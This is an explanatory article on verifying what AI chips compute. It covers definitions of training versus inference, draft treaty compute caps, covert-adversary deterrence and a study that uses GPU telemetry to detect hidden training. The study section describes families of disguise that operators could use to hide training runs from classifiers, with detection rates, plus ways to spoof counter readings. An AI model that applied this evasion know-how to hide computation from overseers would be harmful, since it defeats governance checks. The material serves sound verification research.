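# Verifying what an AI workload is for: training or inference, which model, and which uses

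## The three claims and the parties who check them

AI workload verification means finding out what a set of AI chips has done when the main account comes from the party running them, called the operator. The operator may be an AI company, a firm renting chips in someone else's data center, or a government. The verifier is an outside party that checks the operator's account. The field borrows from computer security, machine learning and nuclear arms control. It is young, and engineers have not yet built many of the devices its proposals rely on.

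An operator's declaration is its statement of what its chips did or will do. Many of the rules that researchers have proposed depend on three claims in that declaration. The inference claim is that the chips only ran finished models and trained none. The model claim is that the model they ran is on an agreed whitelist. The use claim is that the output served no purpose on an agreed list of prohibited uses. An operator can lie about some of these claims and not others.

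### What the chips compute

A language model is a collection of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have trillions of them. It processes and generates text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Chips use the weights to perform a long series of multiplications and additions on a sequence of tokens, which produces a probability for every token that might come next. Each such run is called a forward pass.

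Answering a question takes many forward passes, in two phases. During prefill, the chips process many of the prompt's tokens at once. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running another forward pass to get the next. An answer of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 passes. All of this is inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

Training changes them. The chips run a forward pass on a piece of text whose continuation they already have, and measure how badly the model predicted it. A backward pass then works back through the same calculation to find, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. This number is the weight's gradient. Last comes the optimizer update, which in its simplest form is

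new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

and the cycle starts again on more text. Since training and inference both use forward passes, a verifier who sees one has learned very little. Some kinds of training even consist largely of generating text, so people disagree about where the border runs.

### Rules that depend on the claims

The distinction between training and inference matters because the best-developed proposals forbid large training runs but allow inference. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than people at everything. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations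 (FLOP, a computer's individual arithmetic steps) and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. It also puts new runs above 10^22 FLOP under supervision. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits the amount of computation.

Inference on existing models stays legal under the draft, so people could go on using today's chatbots, provided that any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips sits in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

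If every chip had to be switched off, an inspector could check by looking. Allowing chips to run for one purpose but not another creates the verification problem, because someone has to tell the two apart while the chips are running. To do this, the draft proposes inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, mechanisms on the chips, and re-running declared work. Where these do not give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.

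The other two claims come from a different sort of rule. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the same institute, Cankaya describes rules that rival governments might agree on. One would require every AI system to be on a whitelist before it is deployed, including inside the company that made it, perhaps after it passes a standard set of tests. Another would ban certain uses of any model, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, or helping unapproved users with chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. Cankaya argues that totals are of little help in checking rules like these. A verifier could know how much arithmetic went into a model, or what share of chip time went to training, and still not know which model answered a given request or what the answer was for.

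In 2026 the demand for such checks moved from think tanks into the AI companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In June, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had said that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, according to BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks instead for legislation with audits, resident evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

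These calls also changed how much reassurance the inference claim gives. Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty around training partly because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not seem to do much toward creating superintelligence. They warned that controls on inference would also become necessary if a model could automate a large part of AI research. About a year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. If that is right, a data center that trains nothing can still do the research that the treaty was supposed to stop, and a verifier would need to know which model is running there and what it is being used for.

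### One request, followed through

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short post about a bridge closure. The request reaches a data center over the network. The scaffold, the software around the model, adds standing instructions and any earlier conversation. The chips process all this in prefill and generate the post in decode, and the text goes back over the same link, typically wrapped in a small structured file. A device monitoring that link would pick up the exchange mixed in with everything else that crosses it, which according to Cankaya includes remote logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic.

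For this job, the inference claim is that the chips ran forward passes and left the weights unchanged. Much of the evidence is physical, such as which operations the chips performed, how much power they drew, and how much data they exchanged. Training on many chips normally involves moving gradients between them, and gradients are much larger than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside that can carry tokens but not gradients. A verifier can learn a good deal about the inference claim from such physical evidence without reading the job's text.

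Physical evidence is much less useful for checking the model claim, that the post came from one particular set of weights inside an approved scaffold. Two models of the same size and design perform the same arithmetic on different numbers, so they can look alike from outside. With the prompt, the answer, the settings of the run and the approved weights, a verifier can repeat the computation and see whether it produces the same post. This requires a person, or at least a machine that the verifier relies on, to handle the conversation and the weights.

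Even a complete record may not be enough to verify the use claim. A town council and the organizer of an influence campaign might both ask for the same forty-word post, though the organizer would also ask for ten thousand variations. Who asked, what else they asked for and where the text ended up all help establish the use, and some of that information lies outside the data center.

The evidence thus becomes more intrusive and less conclusive from the inference claim to the use claim. People who design these verification systems rank the difficulties similarly. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Cankaya considers an approved model secretly doing prohibited work the hardest violation to catch, and reasons that a system that could catch it by re-running the computation would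 also catch unapproved models and hidden training.

### Who is checking

How much of this evidence a verifier can get depends on who the verifier is. A cloud provider checking a tenant has a large advantage because it owns the machines. It knows how many chips the tenant rented and for how long, and it can meter their power and traffic. It can do this without reading the tenant's computations, which a tenant with a valuable model will want to keep private. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme that relies on this advantage. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm the notice before granting access to large amounts of computing power. The brief compares this to the checks that airlines make on passengers and banks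 on customers. It also acknowledges that a developer could rent its chips in another country. Checking only before granting access would miss a tenant that rents chips for inference and then trains on them.

A regulator checking a company has no machines of its own, but it can use the law to demand code and logs, question staff, protect whistleblowers and put its own people in the building. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Amodei wants something similar at AI companies, but with evaluators from independent organizations, who would have ongoing access like an employee's. The arrangement is modeled on supervisors inside banks, and Amodei calls it the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Scher and Thiergart say more generally that access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet; for example,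 an inspector who can enter the server room needs less sophisticated sensors.

For a state checking a rival, both advantages shrink. Satellites and spies can show roughly what the rival is building, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but they do not reliably show what the chips compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that a state needs its rival's cooperation for that. In its assessment, states could not verify rules on data-center computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Expert opinions on the hardware differ more widely. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, the most hopeful experts expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others consider it impossible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes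 six largely independent layers of checking that states might use. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These could start soonest, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. States checking rivals also have to worry that the operator has declared only some of its chips, a problem domestic regulators mostly avoid.

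Operators have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Baker and colleagues say that models, data and code need the most protection. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Prompts and answers belong to customers and may contain medical histories or business plans. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will also run AI, and that future treaties may have to cover those uses. In Cankaya's worst case, the operator is a government working with all its companies to cheat, and the verifier is another such alliance trying to steal weights, code and training data.

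Operators therefore least want to show the material that would settle the claims about model and use. Cankaya proposes keeping the readable record inside the operator's building and giving the verifier only cryptographic fingerprints of it. The fingerprints make any later change to the record detectable, so the verifier can have samples of it examined later.

### The cheater who fears exposure

No verifier can watch everything, so it matters what sort of cheating the checks have to withstand. Many of the proposals for states rely, openly or not, on an idea from cryptography called the covert adversary. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines it for settings where parties who distrust one another compute something together from private inputs. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the rules but tries to learn the others'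 secrets, or a malicious one, who will do anything. Protection against malicious opponents was too inefficient for much practical use. The covert adversary falls between the two, because it may break the rules in any way but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this was a fair description of behavior in business, politics and diplomacy.

Their guarantee uses a deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p. With ε = 1/2, an adversary whose cheating would always succeed has at least a 50% chance of being caught, and one whose cheating would succeed 1% of the time has at least a 0.5% chance. The guarantee has to scale with p because the honest parties can't catch an adversary half the time if it behaves honestly 99% of the time.

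Cankaya carries the idea over to AI chips as a rule of thumb. Cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If the penalty is worth twice the gain and the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, the verifier has to catch more than half of all attempts. If being caught also wipes out the gain, catching more than a third is enough. Aumann and Lindell draw the same distinction, and remark that robbing a bank is more tempting if captured robbers may keep the money. Early detection is therefore important for AI. An operator caught in the first week of a secret training run has gained little, but one caught after the last week has finished weights that it can copy and hide.

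Checking a small random sample of jobs can be enough to catch an operator that has to cheat often, but it is unlikely to catch one that needs to cheat only once. Suppose that random audits have a 1% chance of exposing any single forbidden job, independently of the rest. An operator that runs 300 such jobs then has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of staying hidden.

The rule has limits that no sensor can remove. It does not cover a government that decides to train openly. The treaty draft leaves that case to sanctions and, in the end, to other means of disruption. The rule also does not restrain a government that expects a secret run to bring it lasting supremacy. If that gain looks larger than any penalty the others could impose, no detection rate can satisfy the inequality.

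In a data center, a mismatch between record and declaration may come from evasion, from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or from checking software that misjudged an odd case. In Aumann and Lindell's scheme, by contrast, the honest parties announce a cheat only when there has been one. Cankaya warns that an operator has less to fear if it can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Such a system is expected to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce several alarms a day that at first look like cheating. Cankaya proposes measuring the typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on steps of further disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

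## What counts as training and what counts as inference

Before anyone can check whether a data center ran only inference, the parties have to agree on what would make that claim false. In an ordinary training run, the chips run backward passes, the weights change, and the operator ends up with a more capable model, so it hardly matters which of these a rule uses to define training. But AI companies also do a lot of work in which only one or two of these things happen, and then whether the operator's claim is true depends on the definition.

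### Three definitions

A definition based on operations counts work as training if it includes a backward pass. A verifier can test this directly with physical evidence such as power draw and network traffic, without needing to know what the operator wanted.

Under a definition based on effect, work is training if the weights change and the operator keeps the change. A verifier could compare cryptographic fingerprints of the weights before and after a job. Scher and Thiergart also suggest monitoring the weights in the chips' memory, since training rewrites them repeatedly, and they think such monitoring could be ready in less than three years. However, a new fingerprint does not show where the new weights came from, and the fingerprint also changes when chips in normal service switch from one finished model to another. Testing whether the operator kept the change is even harder, because a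 copy may have left the machine before the job ended.

A definition of training by purpose covers all work that helps make a more capable model. The EU's AI Act comes close to this. Recital 111 counts computation toward training if its aim is to make the model more capable before release. Besides pre-training and fine-tuning, this covers generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training. The evidence of purpose consists of research plans, records of which data went into which model, and staff testimony, none of which is on the chips. Whether work counts as training may also depend on later events, since text that a model writes in March may go into a training set in September or never.

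In its guidelines on the act, the European Commission (2025) uses two of these ideas. For most general-purpose models, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", it generally counts all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Developers report their own totals, which they may estimate to within 30%. These rules work because a developer knows why it generated the samples, but a verifier who distrusts the developer doesn't know this.

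*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes a narrower test for doubtful cases. Computation counts as training if it directly updated the final model's weights or produced training inputs that depended on the state of the model at the time. The test therefore includes the games that a game-playing model plays against itself to learn, but excludes standard datasets that any developer could reuse. A verifier would still need records that connect the generated material to a particular training run.

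### The hard cases

In two of the hardest cases, a model generates text for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The table applies the three definitions to these and other cases.

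| Work | Does a backward pass run? | Does the operator keep changed weights? | Does it help make a more capable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |
| Producing synthetic data | No | No | Yes, if someone trains on it |
| Distillation, teacher's part | No | No | Yes |
| Distillation, student's part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Yes | Yes, in the added weights | Usually |
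| Computing gradients only for study | Yes | No | Only through what people learn |
| A run that discards every update | Yes | No | Only through what people learn |
| Fine-tuning without gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning while deployed | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Usually |
| Long reasoning before an answer | No | No | No, but the answers improve |

The text a model generates can carry much of what it has learned. Developers usually throw away the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning after each update. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved them and then trained the original model to imitate them, without using the scores or separating right answers from wrong ones. On a set of logic puzzles, the original model was 71.9 percentage points behind the model that had gone through reinforcement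 learning. After imitating only the last of 1,000 batches of attempts, it was 0.9 points behind. A smaller model learning school mathematics needed more text, ending 5.2 points behind after one batch and 0.9 points behind after fifty.

This shows that an operator can move most of an improvement from one model to another through a modest amount of text. It does not show that generating text creates the ability, because earlier updates had already improved the model that wrote that last batch. A data center that produced the text would have run no backward pass and changed no weights, so its claim to be doing inference would be true if we classify the work by operation or effect, but false if we classify it by purpose.

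LoRA is an easier case if the parties word the effect definition carefully. It trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so a fingerprint of the original model stays the same. The check therefore has to cover everything the operator loads alongside the model. Erben and colleagues count updates to a partly frozen model as training, and LoRA also counts as training under the operation definition because it uses a backward pass.

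Researchers often compute gradients for purposes other than training, such as finding out which words in a prompt, or which parts of the network, most influenced an answer. The operation definition wrongly treats this as training. The European Commission exempts purely diagnostic work from its count, but a verifier who sees only a backward pass can't tell whether the exemption applies.

Runs whose updates the developer deletes are harder to classify. A company might train a hundred small models to find good settings for a large one and then erase them. The Commission does not count exploratory research that improves a model only through the lessons people draw from it. That makes sense if the aim is to estimate how capable a particular model is. But the parties to a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence would have reason to count the same runs, because the lessons are a form of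 progress. They would have to decide this when they write the rule, because sensor data can't determine whether such runs should count.

A developer can fine-tune a model without computing gradients. The developer tries small changes to the weights, runs the model forward to see how well each one does, and shifts the weights in the direction that improves the results. This produces a new model using only forward passes. A developer can also create a new model by merging, which can be done by averaging the weights of two trained models without running either.

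If the operator periodically trains a deployed model on recent conversations, all three definitions count this as training. The scaffold may instead save notes from one task and add them to the prompt of the next. The system then improves with use while its weights stay the same, and neither the operation definition nor the effect definition counts this as training.

### How much of a training run is inference?

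For a model with N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4N. Half of that carries the error back through the layers, and the other half computes the gradient for each weight. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

2ND + 4ND = 6ND operations.

The Commission gives the same total in its guidelines. For a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the total is 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which would put the run in the range that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues places under supervision. The formula is an approximation for models that use all their weights on every token. It leaves out some extra work on very long texts and the optimizer update, which happens once per batch and adds little.

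*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each step of reinforcement learning into generating attempts, scoring them, and learning from them. Only the learning phase includes a backward pass. Suppose that scoring costs nothing and that the model trains once on every token it generates. Each token then costs 2N operations to generate and 6N to train on, so inference makes up 2/8, or 25%, of the total. If the developer keeps only one token in four, each token used for training costs 8N operations of generation and 6N of training, and the share of inference rises to 8/14, or 57%. With k tokens generated for every token trained on,

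inference share = 2k / (2k + 6) = k / (k + 3).

Some methods in use discard many attempts. According to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the DAPO method generates three times as many attempts as the more basic GRPO for a training batch of the same size. If GRPO trains on everything it generates, DAPO's share of inference is 3/6, or 50%. Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case in AlphaGo Zero, the system that taught itself the board game Go. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move, because it explored many possible continuations, and about 10^11 to learn from it, so generation made up more than 99% of that computation.

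A rule that caps training has to specify whether generating training data counts toward the cap. The draft treaty caps further training at 10^23 operations. If the verifier counts only the 6N operations spent on each token used for training, and the developer keeps one generated token in four, the developer can perform about 2.3 × 10^23 operations in total before reaching the cap.

Published measurements give generation's share of training time, not of operations, and most are higher than this arithmetic suggests. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation took at least half the training time for a model with 1.5 billion weights. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports the highest figures. When answers could run to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of the time for a model learning to program and 91% for one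 learning mathematics. At 32,000 tokens or longer, it took more than 95%.

Time and operations differ because generation uses the chips inefficiently. As *SortedRL* (2026) explains, chips that generate text one token at a time must repeatedly fetch the weights from memory, which limits their speed. During learning, they can process many tokens at once. The slowest answers cause further delay. In one run in *EfficientRollout*, 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last took about 88 seconds. Many chips may sit idle in the meantime, which adds time but no operations.

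The share of a training run spent on generation determines what a spot check is likely to find. If generation takes up 91% of the run, an inspector who checks ten random moments has a 39% chance (0.91^10) of seeing only generation. Continuous recording would also capture the learning phases, but only if they happen on the monitored chips, and the operator can generate the attempts in one building and train on them in another.

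### Is the boundary still worth drawing?

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, doubts that rules can rely on the distinction between training and inference for much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling chips, most of them designed for training. Sensors can separate training from inference only while the two kinds of computation look different, and Ansari expects the difference to shrink as their designs converge. Ansari also questions whether training is still the right thing to regulate, since models increasingly gain abilities after their main training run.

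*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) develops that second concern. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers and choosing among them, or giving it tools and memory. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in a model that does more work at inference time. These figures are only illustrative, but 10^24 is also the draft treaty's ceiling for new training runs. If operators can trade training for inference at anything like that rate, the ceiling rules out much less than it seems to.

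According to Ansari, regulating only training, or only inference, gives comparable coverage as long as most of the activity happens at the regulated stage and operators can substitute only a limited amount of one kind of computation for the other. Otherwise the activity moves to the unregulated stage.

There is some evidence that computation is shifting toward post-training, the work that follows the main pre-training run. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on post-training, and say they would not have predicted this a year earlier. They also believe that post-training still depends on extensive pre-training. This is a good reason to keep limits on large runs, though such limits offer less protection against operators who already have a strong pre-trained model.

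Research on detectors suggests that power draw can help distinguish training from inference. In a large synchronous training run, thousands of chips finish a step, exchange gradients and start the next step together, so their power draw rises and falls at a steady rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models inference without a steady rate, because the mix of requests changes from one step to the next. Its simulated inference puts more power into the relevant range of frequencies than training does, but the peaks stand out about ten times less. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses recordings from real chips, including recordings of LoRA, and reports that training remained distinct wherever the optimizer update occurred in the configurations tested. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an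 earlier study of Microsoft's data centers that also found systematic differences in power use.

These results are reasonable evidence against the claim that training and inference already look alike. They do not address the claim that inference can replace training, because a perfect detector would still correctly classify a month of long reasoning as inference. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case, since it includes weight updates that a detector could find, but these may make up a small part of the run.

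### What a program can apply

Of the three definitions, only the one by operation refers entirely to what the chips do while a job is running, so it is the one a program can apply. For the definition by effect, a program can compare the fingerprints of the weights it receives, but it cannot rule out a changed copy elsewhere. Applying the definition by purpose requires someone to judge why the operator did the work and what became of the results.

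An operator can pass a test for gradient computation and still be improving a model. It may be generating attempts or synthetic data for training, running a teacher for another model, or changing weights without gradients. The test also gives a false alarm when a researcher computes gradients only to study a model.

A verifier can count all computation without trying to classify it. Erben and colleagues point out that an estimate from the hardware (the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how busy they were) normally includes everything, so it gives an upper limit on the computation used for training. In a data center that does only reinforcement learning and trains on one in four of the tokens it generates, that limit is about 2.3 times the computation in the learning phases alone. In a data center that also serves millions of customers, nearly all of the computation may go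 to ordinary conversations, which would make the limit too loose to be of much use. To tighten it, the verifier has to find out where the generated text went.

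## Telling training from inference with the chip's own counters

To apply the definition by operation, a verifier has to find out whether a chip ran backward passes. The easiest evidence to collect is data that the chip produces anyway. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers use such data to check their customers' work on behalf of regulators. Heim and colleagues thought that the billing records and basic technical data providers already hold would probably be enough to recognize the training of a frontier model and measure how much computation it took. To learn what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular test on the model, the provider would also need the customer's code and data.

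Earlier studies had told AI jobs apart from other computing, but only when nobody was trying to hide anything. They left open whether the method would work against a customer who disguised a training run. In June 2026, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia addressed that question in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

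### What the counters show

Nvidia's chips constantly measure their own condition, and software can read these measurements through a standard library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these counters: power draw, temperature, how busy the processor and the memory each are, how much memory is in use, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them once a second does not slow the work. The counters do not record prompts, answers or weights.

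Training and inference differ in these readings mostly because training has a steady rhythm, while a chip that answers customers gets busier or idler as the number of requests changes. Training also needs memory for gradients and intermediate results, and its memory use tends to climb at the start and then level off. Rahman and Tajdari therefore measured features such as how regular the power draw is, how soon memory use levels off, and how often the chip switches between working and waiting.

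A single snapshot is much less informative. Of 286 non-training configurations tested on an H100 chip, 101 had a calculated number of arithmetic operations per byte fetched from memory that fell within the range typical of training. Prefill, which like training processes many tokens at once, can match training almost exactly on this measure, but decode differed from training.

However, one reading a second is too slow to capture individual training steps clearly. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a large training job switches between computing and communicating about once a second, and following a cycle properly takes at least two readings per cycle. A classifier must therefore rely on slower patterns and whatever trace of the fast ones remains.

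### The experiment

Rahman and Tajdari collected about 117 chip-hours of readings from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads (though their breakdown by category adds up to only 149). They used nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of the runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised) and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

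Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into short windows, 30 seconds long in the main test, and calculated 166 statistics for each. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window as training or not. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics and casts a vote. They kept all the windows from each run together, so they never tested the forest on a run they had used to build it.

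The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The test used nearly all the runs, so these figures cover disguised training too, although the forest's training data included other examples of the same disguises. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

The method also worked on chips it had not been fitted on. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine GPU models in turn and fitted the forest on the other eight. It scored 100% on eight of the left-out models and at least 99.4% on the ninth, the B200. The forest needed data from a variety of chips to do this, since one fitted only on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-center chips, which is worse than chance. Many of the programs run on the left-out model had also run on the others, so the test varied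 the chips more than the workloads.

The study's narrow range of workloads matters more for a treaty. None of its training categories was reinforcement learning, in which generating text can take up most of the time. No run used more than eight chips, all in one machine, whereas frontier developers train on many thousands. Rahman and Tajdari also list serving many users at once as a gap in their data, though that is the main work of a large inference data center.

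### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, then refitted the classifier with the new examples included. This produced 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been fitted on examples from a family, it detected all further cases from that family. To estimate how well it would detect a new kind of disguise, they left out one family at a time, fitted the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the missing family.

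| Type of disguise | Families | Caught by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Caught by a classifier that had seen only other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating or mixing in other work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods or adding idle time | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
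| Spreading the disguise over several chips | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 43–87% |

The middle column shows why a classifier built only on honest workloads is of little use against workloads designed to evade it. The results in the last column are much better, averaging 95.2% excluding the two families that exploited knowledge of the classifier. The four multi-chip families raise that average, and the 14 single-chip families alone average 93.8%. The multi-chip result is more relevant to large training runs. Chips that train together have to exchange data in characteristic patterns, which gives the classifier more evidence and the evader more to hide. The multi-chip result still needs to be confirmed on clusters of realistic size, where the connections between machines differ from those inside one machine.

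In the last round, the evader knew how the previous classifier worked and at first evaded it up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari refitted the classifier on other similar attacks, it detected 87% of disguised full fine-tuning but only 43% of disguised LoRA, which leaves a fainter trace. They call an evader having this knowledge "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

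A reply posted online, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, disputes that description. States that distrust each other would each want to inspect any classifier used on their chips, so the agreement would give an evader access to it. The reply suggests publishing the method and keeping only the timing and selection of measurements secret. This objection seems right for treaties, which would make the 43–87% range a better guide than the 95.2% average. A cloud provider checking its tenants is in a better position because it can keep its classifier secret.

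A training run that lasts for weeks gives the verifier many chances to catch it, but those chances are not independent. A disguise that makes the classifier mislabel the run in one hour will probably do the same in the next.

Disguising training also slows it down. A chip that sits idle 95% of the time needs 20 times as long to do the same training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such losses make evasion unviable at frontier scale, though they did not establish how much performance the best-informed evader would lose. The loss also depends on who is evading. Mixing inference in with training wastes computation for an operator with no customers, but an operator with millions of customers has to run that inference anyway. The reply points out that some actors are not motivated by money and can spend the extra money and time.

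### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari are optimistic for a more fundamental reason. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as inference on it, so they conclude that it also takes three times the energy. They also conclude that an evader can move this energy around or train less, but cannot eliminate it.

This is a sound argument about energy per token, but a power counter measures only energy. If each operation costs the same amount of energy e, a model with N weights uses

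2N × e × (number of tokens) for inference, and
6N × e × (number of tokens) for training.

Suppose a chip draws 500 watts all day, using 12 kilowatt-hours, and that this is enough energy for inference on 30 million tokens or training on 10 million. A verifier can't tell from the energy reading alone which of the two the chip did. If the verifier also knows that the chip processed 10 million tokens, they can see that it used three times the energy inference would need. But the token count normally comes from the operator, who could declare 30 million, so the verifier would need an independent record of the traffic to check it. They would also need to know the size of the model.

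The energy per operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that it depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them, and its voltage. The operator controls all of these. Decode can also use more energy per operation than training because it fetches so much data, so the real ratio per token may be well below three.

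Rahman and Tajdari's own design does not depend on the energy argument. The version they would deploy first separates AI from other computing, then training from inference. The second step uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings. They removed absolute power levels from it, partly so that an evader could not succeed by imitating those levels. The step's success is therefore evidence that training has a recognizable pattern, which an evader may be able to alter, and not that the threefold difference in energy reveals training.

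### False alarms

Suppose the false-alarm rate of 3.06% applied to every 30-second window on a chip that does only permitted work. A day has 2,880 such windows, so the chip would raise

2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88 false flags a day.

Ten thousand such chips would raise about 880,000.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how much of the work is training. More than half the runs in the experiment were training, which makes most flags correct. In a data center where only 1% of windows are training, the classifier would correctly flag about 0.99% of all windows and wrongly flag about 3.03%, so about three out of four flags would be false.

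To avoid investigating every flag, a verifier could respond only when a chip raises them persistently, or could set a stricter threshold, which the classifier allows without refitting. A stricter threshold would also miss more training. Waiting for persistent flags would filter out random false flags, but many false flags are probably not random. If a program that isn't training resembles it, it will do so in window after window. One chip may then raise thousands of false flags while its neighbors raise none, and someone will have to find out what the program is.

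Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier was trained on data from the same chips, which seems inconsistent with a 3.06% false-alarm rate. The difference may be because the larger test included disguised training. A classifier that has learned to catch training disguised as inference may also flag some inference that resembles disguised training. If so, making the classifier harder to fool would lead to more false accusations against honest operators. The study did not cover multi-user serving, so the number of false accusations in a real data center is unknown.

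### Who controls the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud provider checks a tenant, because the tenant controls its own programs but not the system the provider uses to read the counters. But an operator that owns the machines controls all the software on them and can make it report any numbers, for example by replaying readings from an earlier inference job.

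Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an operator would require three protections:

- a path for reading the counters that the operator cannot tamper with;
- a signature on the readings, made with a key built into the hardware, along with fresh random values that prevent the operator from replaying old readings;
- a secure start-up process which ensures that the operator has not replaced the monitoring software, for instance with a version that labels everything as inference.

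Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, or monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity. Nvidia already sells chips that can issue certificates about some of their software, but the certificates do not protect the counters.

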